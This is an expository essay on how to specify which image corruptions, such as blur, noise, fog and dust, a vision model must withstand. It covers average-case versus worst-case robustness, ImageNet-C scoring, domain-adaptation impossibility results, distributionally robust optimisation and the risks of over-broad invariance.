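# Choosing Which Corruptions a Model Must Withstand Before Building Its Defence

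## What a threat model for corrupted inputs contains

An engineer who wants an image-reading model to be robust, meaning that it keeps giving right answers when the picture gets worse, first has to specify which kinds of degradation it must withstand. Machine-learning models usually learn from clear pictures, and how far the pictures they later receive differ from these depends on where the camera is. A camera behind a car's windscreen is exposed to rain, low sun, fog, darkness, mud on the glass and motion blur, often several at once, in proportions that change with the season and the road. A camera above a conveyor belt has one lamp, one background and one distance to the parts below it. Dust on the lens, an ageing lamp and a belt that sometimes runs fast enough to blur the picture may be nearly the only problems there.

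Security researchers call such a statement a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that it specifies the conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold and exactly what the defence guarantees under them. They were writing about attackers, but most of the idea also applies to corruptions such as dust and fog.

### Corruptions, attacks and changed answers

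A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, sort shifts by what changes. On the factory line, a new lamp changes the inputs. A bad batch of steel changes the mix of correct answers, since more parts are now defective. A stricter quality rule changes the relation between input and answer, so a scratch that used to be acceptable now counts as a defect. Corruptions are shifts of the first kind. A corruption is a change to an input, such as blur, noise or fog, that leaves the correct answer the same. Its severity is how strong it is, usually on a stated scale.

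Usage of the word "shift" varies. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) treats a corrupted image, such as one of a snowy street in Florida, as a rare draw from the same distribution that produced the ordinary images. It reserves "shift" for cases where the distribution itself changes, as when a sign-reading system moves to a country with different signs. This distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply, because an engineer can inspect the training pictures but not the distribution behind them. It is more practical to count fog as a shift whenever the training data had little or none of it.

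The condition that the answer stays the same is easy to break. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tests crowd-counting models on 23 kinds of image degradation. Sixteen, including rain, haze and sensor noise, leave the true head count unchanged. The other seven, such as a narrower field of view or an object in the foreground, can remove people from view, so Hasan and Peng had to correct the count before scoring any model. Otherwise, a model would lose marks for failing to count people who were no longer visible.

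The size of a change does not show whether it is harmless. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same very large maximum change to a single pixel value. The rose hip was still recognisable after noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation, but the fourth change turned the picture into something else. They call the first three changes safe and the fourth unsafe. Only safe changes count as corruptions in this report.

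Like a natural corruption, an attack may leave the correct answer unchanged, but somebody chooses it to make the model fail, often after studying the model. Official and academic sources treat the two separately. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, excludes failures without an adversary from its classification of attacks on machine learning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, describes adversarial testing as necessary in addition to tests of natural failure.

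### Average case and worst case

There are two standard ways to turn a set of corruptions into a single number. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a clean input with correct answer $y$, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that clean inputs come from, and $c(x)$ for the input after corruption $c$. Corruptions turn up in the world with frequencies $P_C$. Average-case robustness is then the expected accuracy over that distribution:

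$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P_C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

This is essentially the definition of corruption robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) gave in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) use it for video in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*. They point out that nobody can compute this robustness exactly, so testers estimate it from a finite list of corruption types and severities.

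Worst-case robustness ignores the frequencies. For each input it takes the most damaging change in the allowed set $C$, and then averages the loss $L$ (a penalty for wrong answers) over inputs:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{c\in C} L\big(f(c(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

Carlini and colleagues write the same expression for an attacker, but replace the list of corruptions with every input within a small distance of $x$.

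A toy example shows how far apart these numbers can be. Suppose a model faces three corruptions, a tester applies each one to the same 100 images, and the model could be deployed in either of two places.

| Corruption | Images right, out of 100 | Frequency above the belt | Frequency on a foggy coast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Sensor noise | 80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Fog or steam | 50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

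Above the belt the average-case accuracy is $0.70\times0.90+0.25\times0.80+0.05\times0.50=0.855$, or 85.5%. On the coast road the same model, with the same weaknesses, gets $0.18+0.16+0.30=0.64$.

Calculating the worst case also requires knowing which images the model gets wrong under each corruption. Suppose that 8 of the 10 blur failures and 12 of the 20 noise failures are also fog failures, and that no image fails under both blur and noise. Then the model fails on $50+2+8=60$ images under at least one corruption. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the expected worst-case loss is 0.60, which is an accuracy of 40% in both places.

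Accuracy under this formula is lower than the 50% the model gets in fog, because the formula uses the worst corruption for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the adversarial version with the minimum outside the probability. Taken literally, their version applies a single worst-case change to the whole dataset, which would give 50% here. A requirement for "worst-case accuracy" should specify whether the worst case is chosen per image or once for the whole dataset.

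*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) takes a middle option and counts an input as a failure only if the model gets it wrong on more than a share $\rho$ of the possible changes, weighted by how likely they are. With $\rho=0.05$, the belt camera's 30 images that fail only in steam no longer count as failures, and its accuracy is 70%. On the coast road, the same $\rho$ removes no failures, and accuracy is again 40%.

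The average case is also much easier to measure, and Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or thousand random samples are often enough. But random samples are poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A model with a low average error rate can also fail on an input very close to the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate how close for a linear classifier on small colour images of 3,072 values each. If it misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image, and those copies typically lie at a distance of 5.54 from the original, then some misclassified input lies at a distance of only about 0.23.

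The choice between mean and worst-case performance may matter less when the aim is only to rank models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very high correlation between models' mean performance over a set of corruptions and their performance under the worst one. But safety requirements usually set a minimum level of performance, and a correlation can't show whether a model's worst-case performance meets it.

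### From attackers to weather

A security threat model typically lists an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be any error or a particular one, such as making the model read a stop sign as a speed limit. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's internals down to nothing. Capabilities are the changes the attacker can make, such as altering each pixel by at most a fixed amount. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add the order of play. If the attacker moves first, using a procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model, that procedure defines a distribution over inputs, which the defender can sample and train on.

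Weather and worn lamps are always in that position. They have no goal, and fog does not thicken because a classifier is bad at fog. So the entries for goals and knowledge drop out. The entry for capabilities becomes a description of what the air, the light, the lens and the electronics can physically do to a picture. (The independence isn't perfect. A car that slows down in rain gets less motion blur, so its own decisions affect its inputs a little.)

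Natural corruptions, unlike those an adaptive attacker chooses, have frequencies, which $P_C$ represents. In principle, an engineer can estimate these from plant logs, weather records or a few months of stored images. Drenkow and colleagues observe that a model can score well on expected loss even if it fails in rare conditions, because those conditions barely affect the average. They propose testing on a deliberately altered distribution in which, for example, snow is common but everything else, including the street signs, is unchanged. A good threat model would therefore list the estimated frequencies separately from those used for testing.

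### What a complete statement needs

Here is a full statement for the belt camera, with made-up values:

| Part | Example for the belt camera |
|---|---|
| Corruption types | Motion blur, dust on the lens, a dimming lamp |
| Severities | Blur up to 6 pixels; up to 5% of the lens covered; lamp between 60% and 100% of its rated output |
| Combinations | Any two at once, and all three at half strength |
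| Frequencies | Taken from six months of stored images |
| Tolerated loss | At most 2 percentage points below clean accuracy, for every entry separately |
| Outside the range | Stop the belt and call an operator |

The first three rows make up the range, the set of conditions the developer promises to handle.

Severities cause the most trouble in practice, because "level 3" means little on its own. Hasan and Peng warn that their light, moderate and high levels are ordered within each corruption but are not equally difficult across corruptions. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*) tested three image classifiers built on CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, and set five severity levels using standard measures of image similarity. At the top level, the classifiers were right on 5 to 9% of images under Gaussian noise and on 47 to 54% when patches of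 the image were masked out. Stating severity in physical units helps where such units exist. For rain and snow, Hasan and Peng instead chose settings that kept the artificial weather within the range seen in real photographs.

The upper limit of severity also needs a justification, since enough blur will hide anything. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this limit on human perception. The researchers had about 2,000 participants recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, and measured each alteration on a scale where 0 means no visible loss of quality and values near 1 mean severe loss. Their requirement for frost is that the model's accuracy be no lower than on the original images for visual changes up to 0.84. This specifies the type of corruption, its limit and the tolerated loss of accuracy, which is zero. A separate requirement,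 that the model keep the same labels whether or not they were right, has its own limit of 0.91. Measuring the visible effect also has an advantage over measuring the setting that produced it, because the same setting can have opposite effects on different images. Extra brightness, for example, makes objects easier to see in a dark image and harder to see in a bright one.

Fifteen corruption types at five severities make 75 single conditions but 2,625 pairs of different types, even if the order doesn't matter. Developers can rarely test them all, so a threat model that doesn't mention combinations probably covers only single corruptions, and readers should interpret it that way.

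People tend to leave out the last row, but a dispute in control engineering, where worst-case design has a long history, gives a reason to fill it in. In *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argue that probabilistic designs, which accept a small known risk of failure, can be safer than worst-case ones. They show that some control problems have a conventional worst-case solution only if the designer assumes that some possible conditions won't occur, and that the risk from those conditions can exceed the risk that a probabilistic design accepts openly. A worst-case guarantee covers only the stated range of conditions, and worse ones may occur outside it. For automated vehicles, this range is called the operational design domain, and it includes the roads, weather, light and speeds in which the driving system is designed to operate.

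### Ways of writing the range down

The simplest threat model is a list of named corruption types, each with a severity. Anyone can read it and test a model against it, but it leaves out corruptions that fall between or beyond its entries.

In security research, a threat model is usually a bound on distance. Muthukumar and colleagues write it as a pair $(d,\varepsilon)$, where the function $d$ scores how threatening a change is and the threshold $\varepsilon$ is the highest score allowed. The most common choice for $d$ is a norm, which measures the size of the change in pixel values. A norm is exact and convenient for optimisation, but it fits blur and noise badly, as the rose hip example shows. A bound loose enough to allow a heavy but harmless blur also allows changes that turn the object into something else, so a model whose prediction stayed the same under every allowed change would sometimes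 be wrong. Muthukumar and colleagues instead propose scoring a change by how far it moves the image towards training examples of other classes.

A third form describes the process that corrupts the image. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, use a function $G(x,\delta)$ that takes a clean image $x$ and a setting $\delta$, such as the amount of snow, and returns the image as it would look under that setting. The range is then a set of settings, and $G(x,\delta)$ replaces $c(x)$ in the worst-case formula. For rotation or scaling, the function is known. There is no known formula for turning a sunny street into a snowy one, so for weather they train a second neural network to do it, and any claim of robustness then depends on how realistic that network's snow is. These functions can also be chained to describe combinations of corruptions.

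The most abstract form is the set of all input distributions within some distance of the training distribution. It suits gradual drift, where the mix of conditions changes a bit from month to month. However, it is hard to interpret, and few engineers could say whether a given distance includes a foggy morning.

### ImageNet-C, the standard example

Most work on corruptions uses a named list, and most of the lists descend from one. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich took its validation images and applied 15 types of artificial corruption to them, each at five severities, and called the result ImageNet-C:

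- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Scoring starts from the error rate $E^f_{s,c}$ of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Since some corruptions are harder than others, the authors divide by the errors of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

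$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean of the 15 values is called the mean corruption error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7%, but its values for individual corruptions ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur.

A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only how much corruption increases the error. ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Most of its apparent gain in robustness came from its lower error on clean images.

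The mCE is an average-case measure that implicitly sets $P_C$ by weighting every corruption type equally. Seven of the 15 types are noise or blur, so these make up nearly half the terms of the average, regardless of how often they occur in a given camera's images. Yi and colleagues thought this balance was wrong for video. Only two of their 12 types are noise or blur, and they added rain and faults of compression and transmission, such as lost packets. The 15 types also include almost no combinations. One occurs unintentionally because the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the "Gaussian noise" images also have slight compression damage.

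ImageNet-C is meant to measure how a model copes with corruptions that are new to it, so Hendrycks and Dietterich say that networks should not train on the benchmark's corruptions. A model fitted to them would look more robust than it is, and they say that researchers who train on them anyway should state this plainly. Training with other distortions is allowed, as are ordinary cropping and mirroring. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

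Recent studies still use the list. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests object detectors on the same 15 types, and Zhang and colleagues (2026) took four of their ten corruptions from the list. Their CLIP-based models lost up to 66 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, so corrupted inputs are still a problem for newer networks.

### One scale with three steps

Robustness claims differ in how much the developer knew about the corruptions before training. Single-corruption robustness is good performance under one corruption known in advance, such as the blur from a conveyor belt moving at a known speed. Listed-corruption robustness is good performance under every corruption on a list known in advance. A good mean over the list is not enough, because the model could still fail on one entry. Unspecified-corruption robustness is good performance under corruptions that nobody named or used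 while building the defence.

What a test can establish depends on whether the threat model lists the corruptions. A developer can test every corruption on a list. When the corruptions are unspecified, a test can cover only a sample, because nobody can list them all, and the result depends on who chose the sample.

The same images can serve for either kind of claim. A team that trains on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and then reports its mCE has measured robustness to listed corruptions. A team that follows the rule against training on them has measured something closer to robustness to unspecified corruptions, so the two scores are not comparable even if the numbers match. *Physical AI* makes the same point about attacks, where success rates under different threat models can't be compared directly. The relevant score depends on the camera. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*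 (2024) quotes a complaint that benchmarks like ImageNet-C only consider models with no prior knowledge of the corruption, even when the model will meet the same one repeatedly, and therefore understate robustness in many applications. This complaint clearly applies to the belt camera, because its engineers know about the dust.

The boundary between the last two steps is also blurry. The ImageNet-C rules permit training with uniform noise, which is closely related to the Gaussian noise in the test. A model trained within the rules can therefore be tested on a corruption very like one it was trained on, even though the test corruption is supposed to be new.

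## The argument for choosing the range of shifts first

The belt camera's engineers could skip the threat model, train the most robust network they know how to build, and see how it copes. The argument that they should choose a range first has four premises:

1. If any shift at all is allowed, no method can succeed.
2. Testers can check a claim of robustness only against a stated range.
3. The best defence depends on the shift.
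4. A range that is too broad, or has the wrong shape, can make a model worse.

The strong conclusion is that developers must specify the range of shifts before they build the defence. A weaker one is that they should state the range before they test the defence and publish a claim about it. Some of the premises support only the weaker conclusion.

### If any shift is allowed

Suppose the factory's model labels each part "good" or "defective" and gets 970 of 1,000 right. Then the correct labels swap, so that every part that used to count as good now counts as defective and vice versa, while the pictures stay the same. The model now gets 30 right. The engineers could have prepared for the swap by reversing the model's output, but without the swap, the reversed model would have got 30 right.

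With two possible answers, a model with error rate $e$ before the swap has error rate $1-e$ after it. The two rates add up to 1, so every model is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. More data and better training methods don't help, because the training data and the new pictures are the same in both worlds.

A standard bound shows the same thing. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, limits the error on new data to the best achievable error, plus a cost for learning from a finite sample, plus two terms for the shift:

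$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,|f_{\text{old}}(X)-f_{\text{new}}(X)|\;+\;2\,d_{TV}(P_{\text{old}},P_{\text{new}})$$

Here $f(X)$ is the probability that input $X$ has the label "defective", and $d_{TV}$ measures how much the distributions of inputs differ, from 0 to 1. In the label flip the inputs don't change, so the second term is 0. But $f$ changes by 1 on every input, so the first term is 2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit it.

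The label flip is not a corruption, since the correct answer changes. Someone who wants general robustness to fog and blur could fairly reply that nobody asked for robustness to that. A more relevant result comes from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, because it holds even when the rule linking inputs to answers stays fixed. Domain adaptation means using data from one source to make predictions about data from another. In their set-up, the learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution $Q$ and unlabelled examples from the target distribution $P$, but no labels from the target. It then competes with the best classifier in some set $H$. They consider three assumptions:

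- **Covariate shift:** any given input has the same correct answer, or the same probabilities of each answer, in both distributions.
- **Similar inputs:** the two distributions give similar probability to every region where two classifiers in $H$ could disagree.
- **A shared good classifier:** some $h$ in $H$ does well on both, so that $\lambda_H=\inf_{h\in H}[\mathrm{Err}_Q(h)+\mathrm{Err}_P(h)]$ is small.

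Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good classifier are together enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift combined with only one of them is not enough. In each case, they construct a pair of input distributions such that, for any learner and any sample size, some labelling rule satisfies the assumptions but gives the learner an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

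The proof flips labels only where there is no training data. In the case with similar inputs, the training inputs are at the odd positions along a line and the target inputs are at the even positions, with all the positions packed closely together. All the training labels are 0. The target labels might be all 0 or all 1, and covariate shift holds either way because no position occurs in both sets. The learner again receives the same data in both worlds, and its two error rates add up to 1.

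These theorems show that learning can fail under some labelling, not that a network trained on clear pictures will fail on foggy ones. They apply only when the learner has no labelled target data and, for the odd and even positions, when $H$ is simple compared with the number of possible inputs. Heavy fog probably satisfies covariate shift and the assumption of a shared good classifier, since one network trained on both kinds of picture can often handle both. But foggy pictures look very different from clear ones, so the assumption of similar inputs fails, and by the theorem the other two alone guarantee nothing.

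A popular remedy is to re-weight the training data so that examples resembling the new inputs count for more. Ben-David and colleagues show how this can make a model worse. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correct answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else, and the model can only choose a cut-off, answering 1 below it and 0 above. The best cut-off is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth wrong. Suppose also that the new inputs all fall in that top tenth. If the correct answer there is still 1, the ordinary model is always wrong and re-weighting makes it always right. If the answer there has become 0, the ordinary model is always right and re-weighting makes it always wrong. The unlabelled inputs are identical in the two cases, so they can't be used to tell which case applies.

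*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) finds that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although many of those examples can be unlabelled. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues, however, that the hard cases behind this kind of result would be hard to learn even without a shift, so they are weak evidence about problems that a model can learn under ordinary conditions.

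A more basic objection is that these proofs don't account for the structure of natural images. Fog scatters light and lowers contrast, but it roughly preserves the shape of a lorry and doesn't relabel the even positions. People also recognise things through distortions they have never seen before. Ben-David and colleagues accept the general point. They write that adaptation clearly works for people, for animals and in practical machine learning, and they attribute this to some relationship between the old data and the new.

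I think this objection succeeds against the strong reading of the premise.

Success depends on some assumption about which shifts occur, but that assumption can be implicit in a network's architecture or pre-training data. The theorems rule out a guarantee that places no restriction on the shifts, so a developer who wants to prove that a model will work under a shift must specify the shift. Without that specification, a model can still do well in practice if the shifts that occur fit its implicit assumption, as they often do.

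### Claims that a test can refute

Carlini and colleagues give a different reason for specifying a threat model, and this reason applies even to defences that have nothing to do with security. A scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. They say that without a threat model, claims about defences are often either unfalsifiable or trivially easy to falsify.

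The claim "Our camera is robust to blur" has both faults. A critic can refute it by blurring a picture to a uniform grey, on which the model will fail. Or the developer can dismiss any failure by saying that the claim was not meant to cover that much blur. "At least 98% accuracy under motion blur of up to 6 pixels" prevents both responses because it specifies the amount of blur and the required accuracy.

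The stated range also limits which attacks can refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist changes with an $L_2$ norm (the straight-line distance between two images) of at most 1.5. An attack that instead changes each pixel value by up to 0.1 may reveal something useful about the defence, but it doesn't break it. On a small colour image of 3,072 values, changing every value by 0.1 moves the image a distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$, far outside the claimed limit. Similarly, a failure at 9 pixels of blur is worth knowing about but doesn't refute a claim about 6 pixels.

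What counts as a refutation also depends on the kind of claim. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) separates empirical claims, which report how often a defence worked in a test, from certified claims, which guarantee that the model's answer for a particular input stays the same under every allowed change. One counterexample inside the guaranteed region refutes a certified claim but not an empirical one, because a reported accuracy of 98% already includes failures on 2% of the inputs.

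To refute the 98% figure, a tester has to repeat the measurement under the stated conditions and get a clearly lower rate. If the figure is right, 1,000 new blurred pictures should produce about 20 errors, give or take 4 or 5. Twenty-six errors would be only weak evidence against it, but 60 would refute it.

Jung and Szyller designed their own audit to find weak points that such averages hide. They gave a wrong label to 1% of the training images, which they call canaries, and trained a defended model on the full set. They then searched for a small change to each canary that would make the model predict its original label. With a standard defence, which trains on attacked images, ordinary attacks succeeded on 37% of the test images that the model had classified correctly, while the search succeeded on 91% of the canaries whose wrong label the model had learned. Accuracy under attack on the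 normal test set was similar with canaries in the training data (51%) and without them (49%).

The 91% doesn't contradict the 51%, since the two figures describe different images. The canaries are mislabelled images chosen because they probably lie near the boundary between two classes, so one would expect them to be fragile, which makes the 91% less alarming. But the audit shows that a model can satisfy its published average while some inputs have almost no protection. For two certified defences, Jung and Szyller found no counterexample inside any guaranteed region, but the regions were much smaller for canaries. Under one of the defences, the average radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images.

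A range is harder to state for free text. A limit on the number of changed words describes harmless rewording poorly, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and changing every word can preserve it. No list of acceptable paraphrases could be complete either.

A claim can be testable without a list or a distance, as long as people can decide whether a particular case falls inside the range. Gilmer and colleagues describe several such ranges. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or re-film the video in any way that still lets viewers watch the fight. A spammer's message has to carry the advertisement, and malware has to run. For text, the rule could be "any rewording that a panel of readers judges to mean the same". Readers will disagree about some cases, so the developer should say in advance how to settle those. A clear failure on an obvious paraphrase would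 still count against the claim.

Falsifiability requires stating the range before the test. An engineer could build a model with no particular range in mind, write one down afterwards, and then test the model on fresh pictures, and the test would still be valid. If the engineer wrote the range down after seeing the results, it would be easy to draw it around the successes. So this premise supports "should state" and adds that the statement should come before the test, but it gives no reason to specify the range before building the model.

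### Different shifts, different defences

The case for choosing earlier is stronger if the choice affects what to build. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tested this on a large scale. They compared 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models. Each dataset had a label to predict and another attribute that the model should ignore. If the task is to name a shape and the attribute to ignore is its colour, their three shifts look like this:

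| Shift | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Colour and shape usually go together | Colour and shape are independent |
| Low-data drift | Very few red shapes | All colours equally common |
| Unseen data | No red shapes at all | All colours equally common |

No method was best in every case. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was to train a second network to generate versions of the images with a different value of the attribute, and to add these to the training data. Under low-data drift, pre-training on ImageNet worked best. It was also among the best methods overall for unseen data, but not on microscope images of tissue from different hospitals or photographs from wildlife cameras.

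The task mattered as well. Randomly altering colours during training was essential on two datasets of simple rendered objects but harmful on the tissue images. On one dataset of simple shapes, every method handled unseen shapes perfectly when the task was to name the colour, but not unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. Wiles and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on cases where they know something about the shift, instead of looking for one algorithm that handles every shift.

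The best objection to this advice also comes from Wiles and colleagues' results. Pre-training and simple augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) helped in many of the settings, so a developer who knows nothing about the coming shift can sensibly start with them. Wiles and colleagues also admit that it is unclear how to identify the exact shift in a given application. Their models were ResNets and other networks of 2021, trained on far less varied data than today's large models, so the gap between a general method and a tailored one may have changed since.

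Robustness to corruptions is sometimes the wrong remedy. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on tables of data about one population, such as US census records, and used to make predictions about another. Namkoong, describing this joint work in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, reports that in 80% of the 169 pairs of populations where performance dropped significantly, the drop was mainly caused by a change in the relation between input and answer, not a change in the inputs.

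For example, a model trained on Californian data to predict income did badly in Puerto Rico. The model did not use language as an input, but language affects what people earn in many occupations, and the two places have different official languages. Adding information about language improved the predictions. Re-weighting the Californian records would have been the wrong fix, because they contained no information about language.

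The 80% comes from tables about people and shouldn't be applied to cameras, since fog doesn't change what a stop sign means. But the factory line has a similar problem when the stricter quality rule turns an acceptable scratch into a defect. Training on blurred and dusty pictures wouldn't help with that, and a team could easily waste months on such training if nobody had asked which kind of shift to expect.

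Some defences can't even start without a range. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, trains a model to minimise its worst expected loss over a chosen set of distributions $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The set $\mathcal{U}$, called the ambiguity set, often contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. The maximum is taken over distributions for the whole dataset, not over changes to each image separately.

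The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ can decide which model wins. Take two candidate models with these accuracies:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 90% | 80% |
| Sensor noise | 80% | 75% |
| Fog or steam | 50% | 70% |

If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every possible mixture of the three conditions, the worst mixture for both models is pure fog. Model A's error rate is then 50% and model B's is 30%, so DRO selects B. If $\mathcal{U}$ allows at most 10% fog, the worst mixture is 10% fog and 90% noise. Model A's error rate is then $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.2=23\%$ and model B's is $0.1\times0.3+0.9\times0.25=25.5\%$, so DRO selects A.

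Namkoong says that, in practice, modellers choose the ambiguity set mostly for mathematical convenience. An analysis of 10,000 DRO models found that the type of model, such as a collection of decision trees or a neural network, mattered more than the ambiguity set, whose effect was inconsistent across prediction tasks. The worst-case distributions used in training did not match the real populations to which the models were later applied. Namkoong still finds DRO useful where people can describe the real shifts compactly, as with fairness across demographic groups, and recommends building the ambiguity set from observed differences.

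This premise therefore supports specifying the range before building, but how strongly depends on the method. DRO needs a set of distributions and augmentation needs alterations to apply, so a developer who uses either has chosen a range, deliberately or not. Leaving the range open handicaps a developer who relies on broad pre-training, but it is unclear by how much.

### Ranges that are too broad or the wrong shape

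Robustness means insensitivity, so an engineer who cautiously chooses a very wide range of shifts may make the model insensitive to things that matter.

Suppose a scratch on a steel part is 2 pixels wide and 40 grey levels darker than the metal, on a scale from 0 to 255. Motion blur of $k$ pixels across the scratch spreads out the dark area and reduces its contrast to about $80/k$ levels. A 6-pixel blur leaves a contrast of about 13 levels, which is faint but visible, while a 40-pixel blur leaves 2 levels, which ordinary camera noise can easily hide.

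If the engineers include 40-pixel blur in the training data, the network receives pairs of nearly identical pictures, one labelled "defective" and the other "good", and can't get both right. If 2% of parts have scratches, the easiest solution is to call every heavily blurred part good, which is correct 98% of the time but misses every scratch. The network might also become less sensitive to thin dark lines in sharp pictures, although that depends on the network and the training. A scratched part is still defective under heavy blur, but the picture no longer shows the scratch, so the sensible response is to stop the belt.

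Researchers call this kind of fault excessive invariance. Muthukumar and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between stability and correctness, in which demanding more stability than the task allows forces wrong answers. As with the rose hip, a limit on pixel changes can have this effect, because a limit of 40 levels also allows someone to paint out the scratch.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes a related criticism of methods that force a network's internal description of its inputs to look the same in every setting. The theory behind these methods does not account for the harm done by discarding information, and complete sameness is often much stricter than the task requires. Caution also had a drawback in Namkoong's DRO results, where tree-based models trained on DRO's worst-case distribution did better in the worst of 50 target states but much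 worse overall.

The measure that Muthukumar and colleagues propose instead of a norm, Projected Displacement, tries to give the range a better shape. For an image $x$, it takes a selection of training images $\tilde{x}$ from other classes and treats the direction towards each one as unsafe. The score of a change $\delta$ is

$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{\tfrac12\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde{x}-x}{\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert}$$

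The numerator is how far the change moves the image in an unsafe direction. A score of 1 means the change has moved the image halfway to an example of another class.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on ImageNet with 30 types of corruption at five severities, using 5,000 images for each combination. They could set a threshold that admitted most of the corruptions and excluded changes that turned one class into another. No threshold on the largest pixel change did this. Weather and digital corruptions still got high scores when they were severe, which seems reasonable, since they often remove most of what is recognisable in the picture.

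The scratch shows both what the measure gets right and where it could go wrong. Suppose the only comparison image is the same part without its scratch, and the metal is otherwise uniform:

| Change to the scratched picture | Contrast left | Largest pixel change | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur over 3 pixels | 27 | 13 | 0.67 |
| Blur over 20 pixels | 4 | 36 | 1.8 |
| Scratch painted out | 0 | 40 | 2.0 |
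| Whole picture 40 levels brighter | 40 | 40 | 2.0 |

The measure correctly accepts mild blur and rejects heavy blur. But it gives a brighter lamp the same score as painting out the scratch, because brightening the whole picture also brightens the scratched pixels. The problem may be smaller in practice, since real training sets contain many varied comparison images. It could still matter on a factory line, where good and bad parts look almost the same.

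Muthukumar and colleagues also define an exact version of the score, and prove that a perfect classifier keeps the same answer after any change that scores up to 1. Computing the exact score requires the correct answer for every possible picture, which the classifier is meant to provide.

A range can also be precise and have little to do with any real danger. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues made this complaint about research on attacks. Most of the defence papers they surveyed assumed that an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly, as measured by a norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example.

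Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants to fool a self-driving car could simply knock the sign over, rather than subtly alter it as researchers had feared. Wind also knocks signs over, and some junctions that should have a sign never had one, so the car has to be safe without the sign anyway. A classifier that resists tiny alterations but misreads ordinary signs more often would be a bad trade. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

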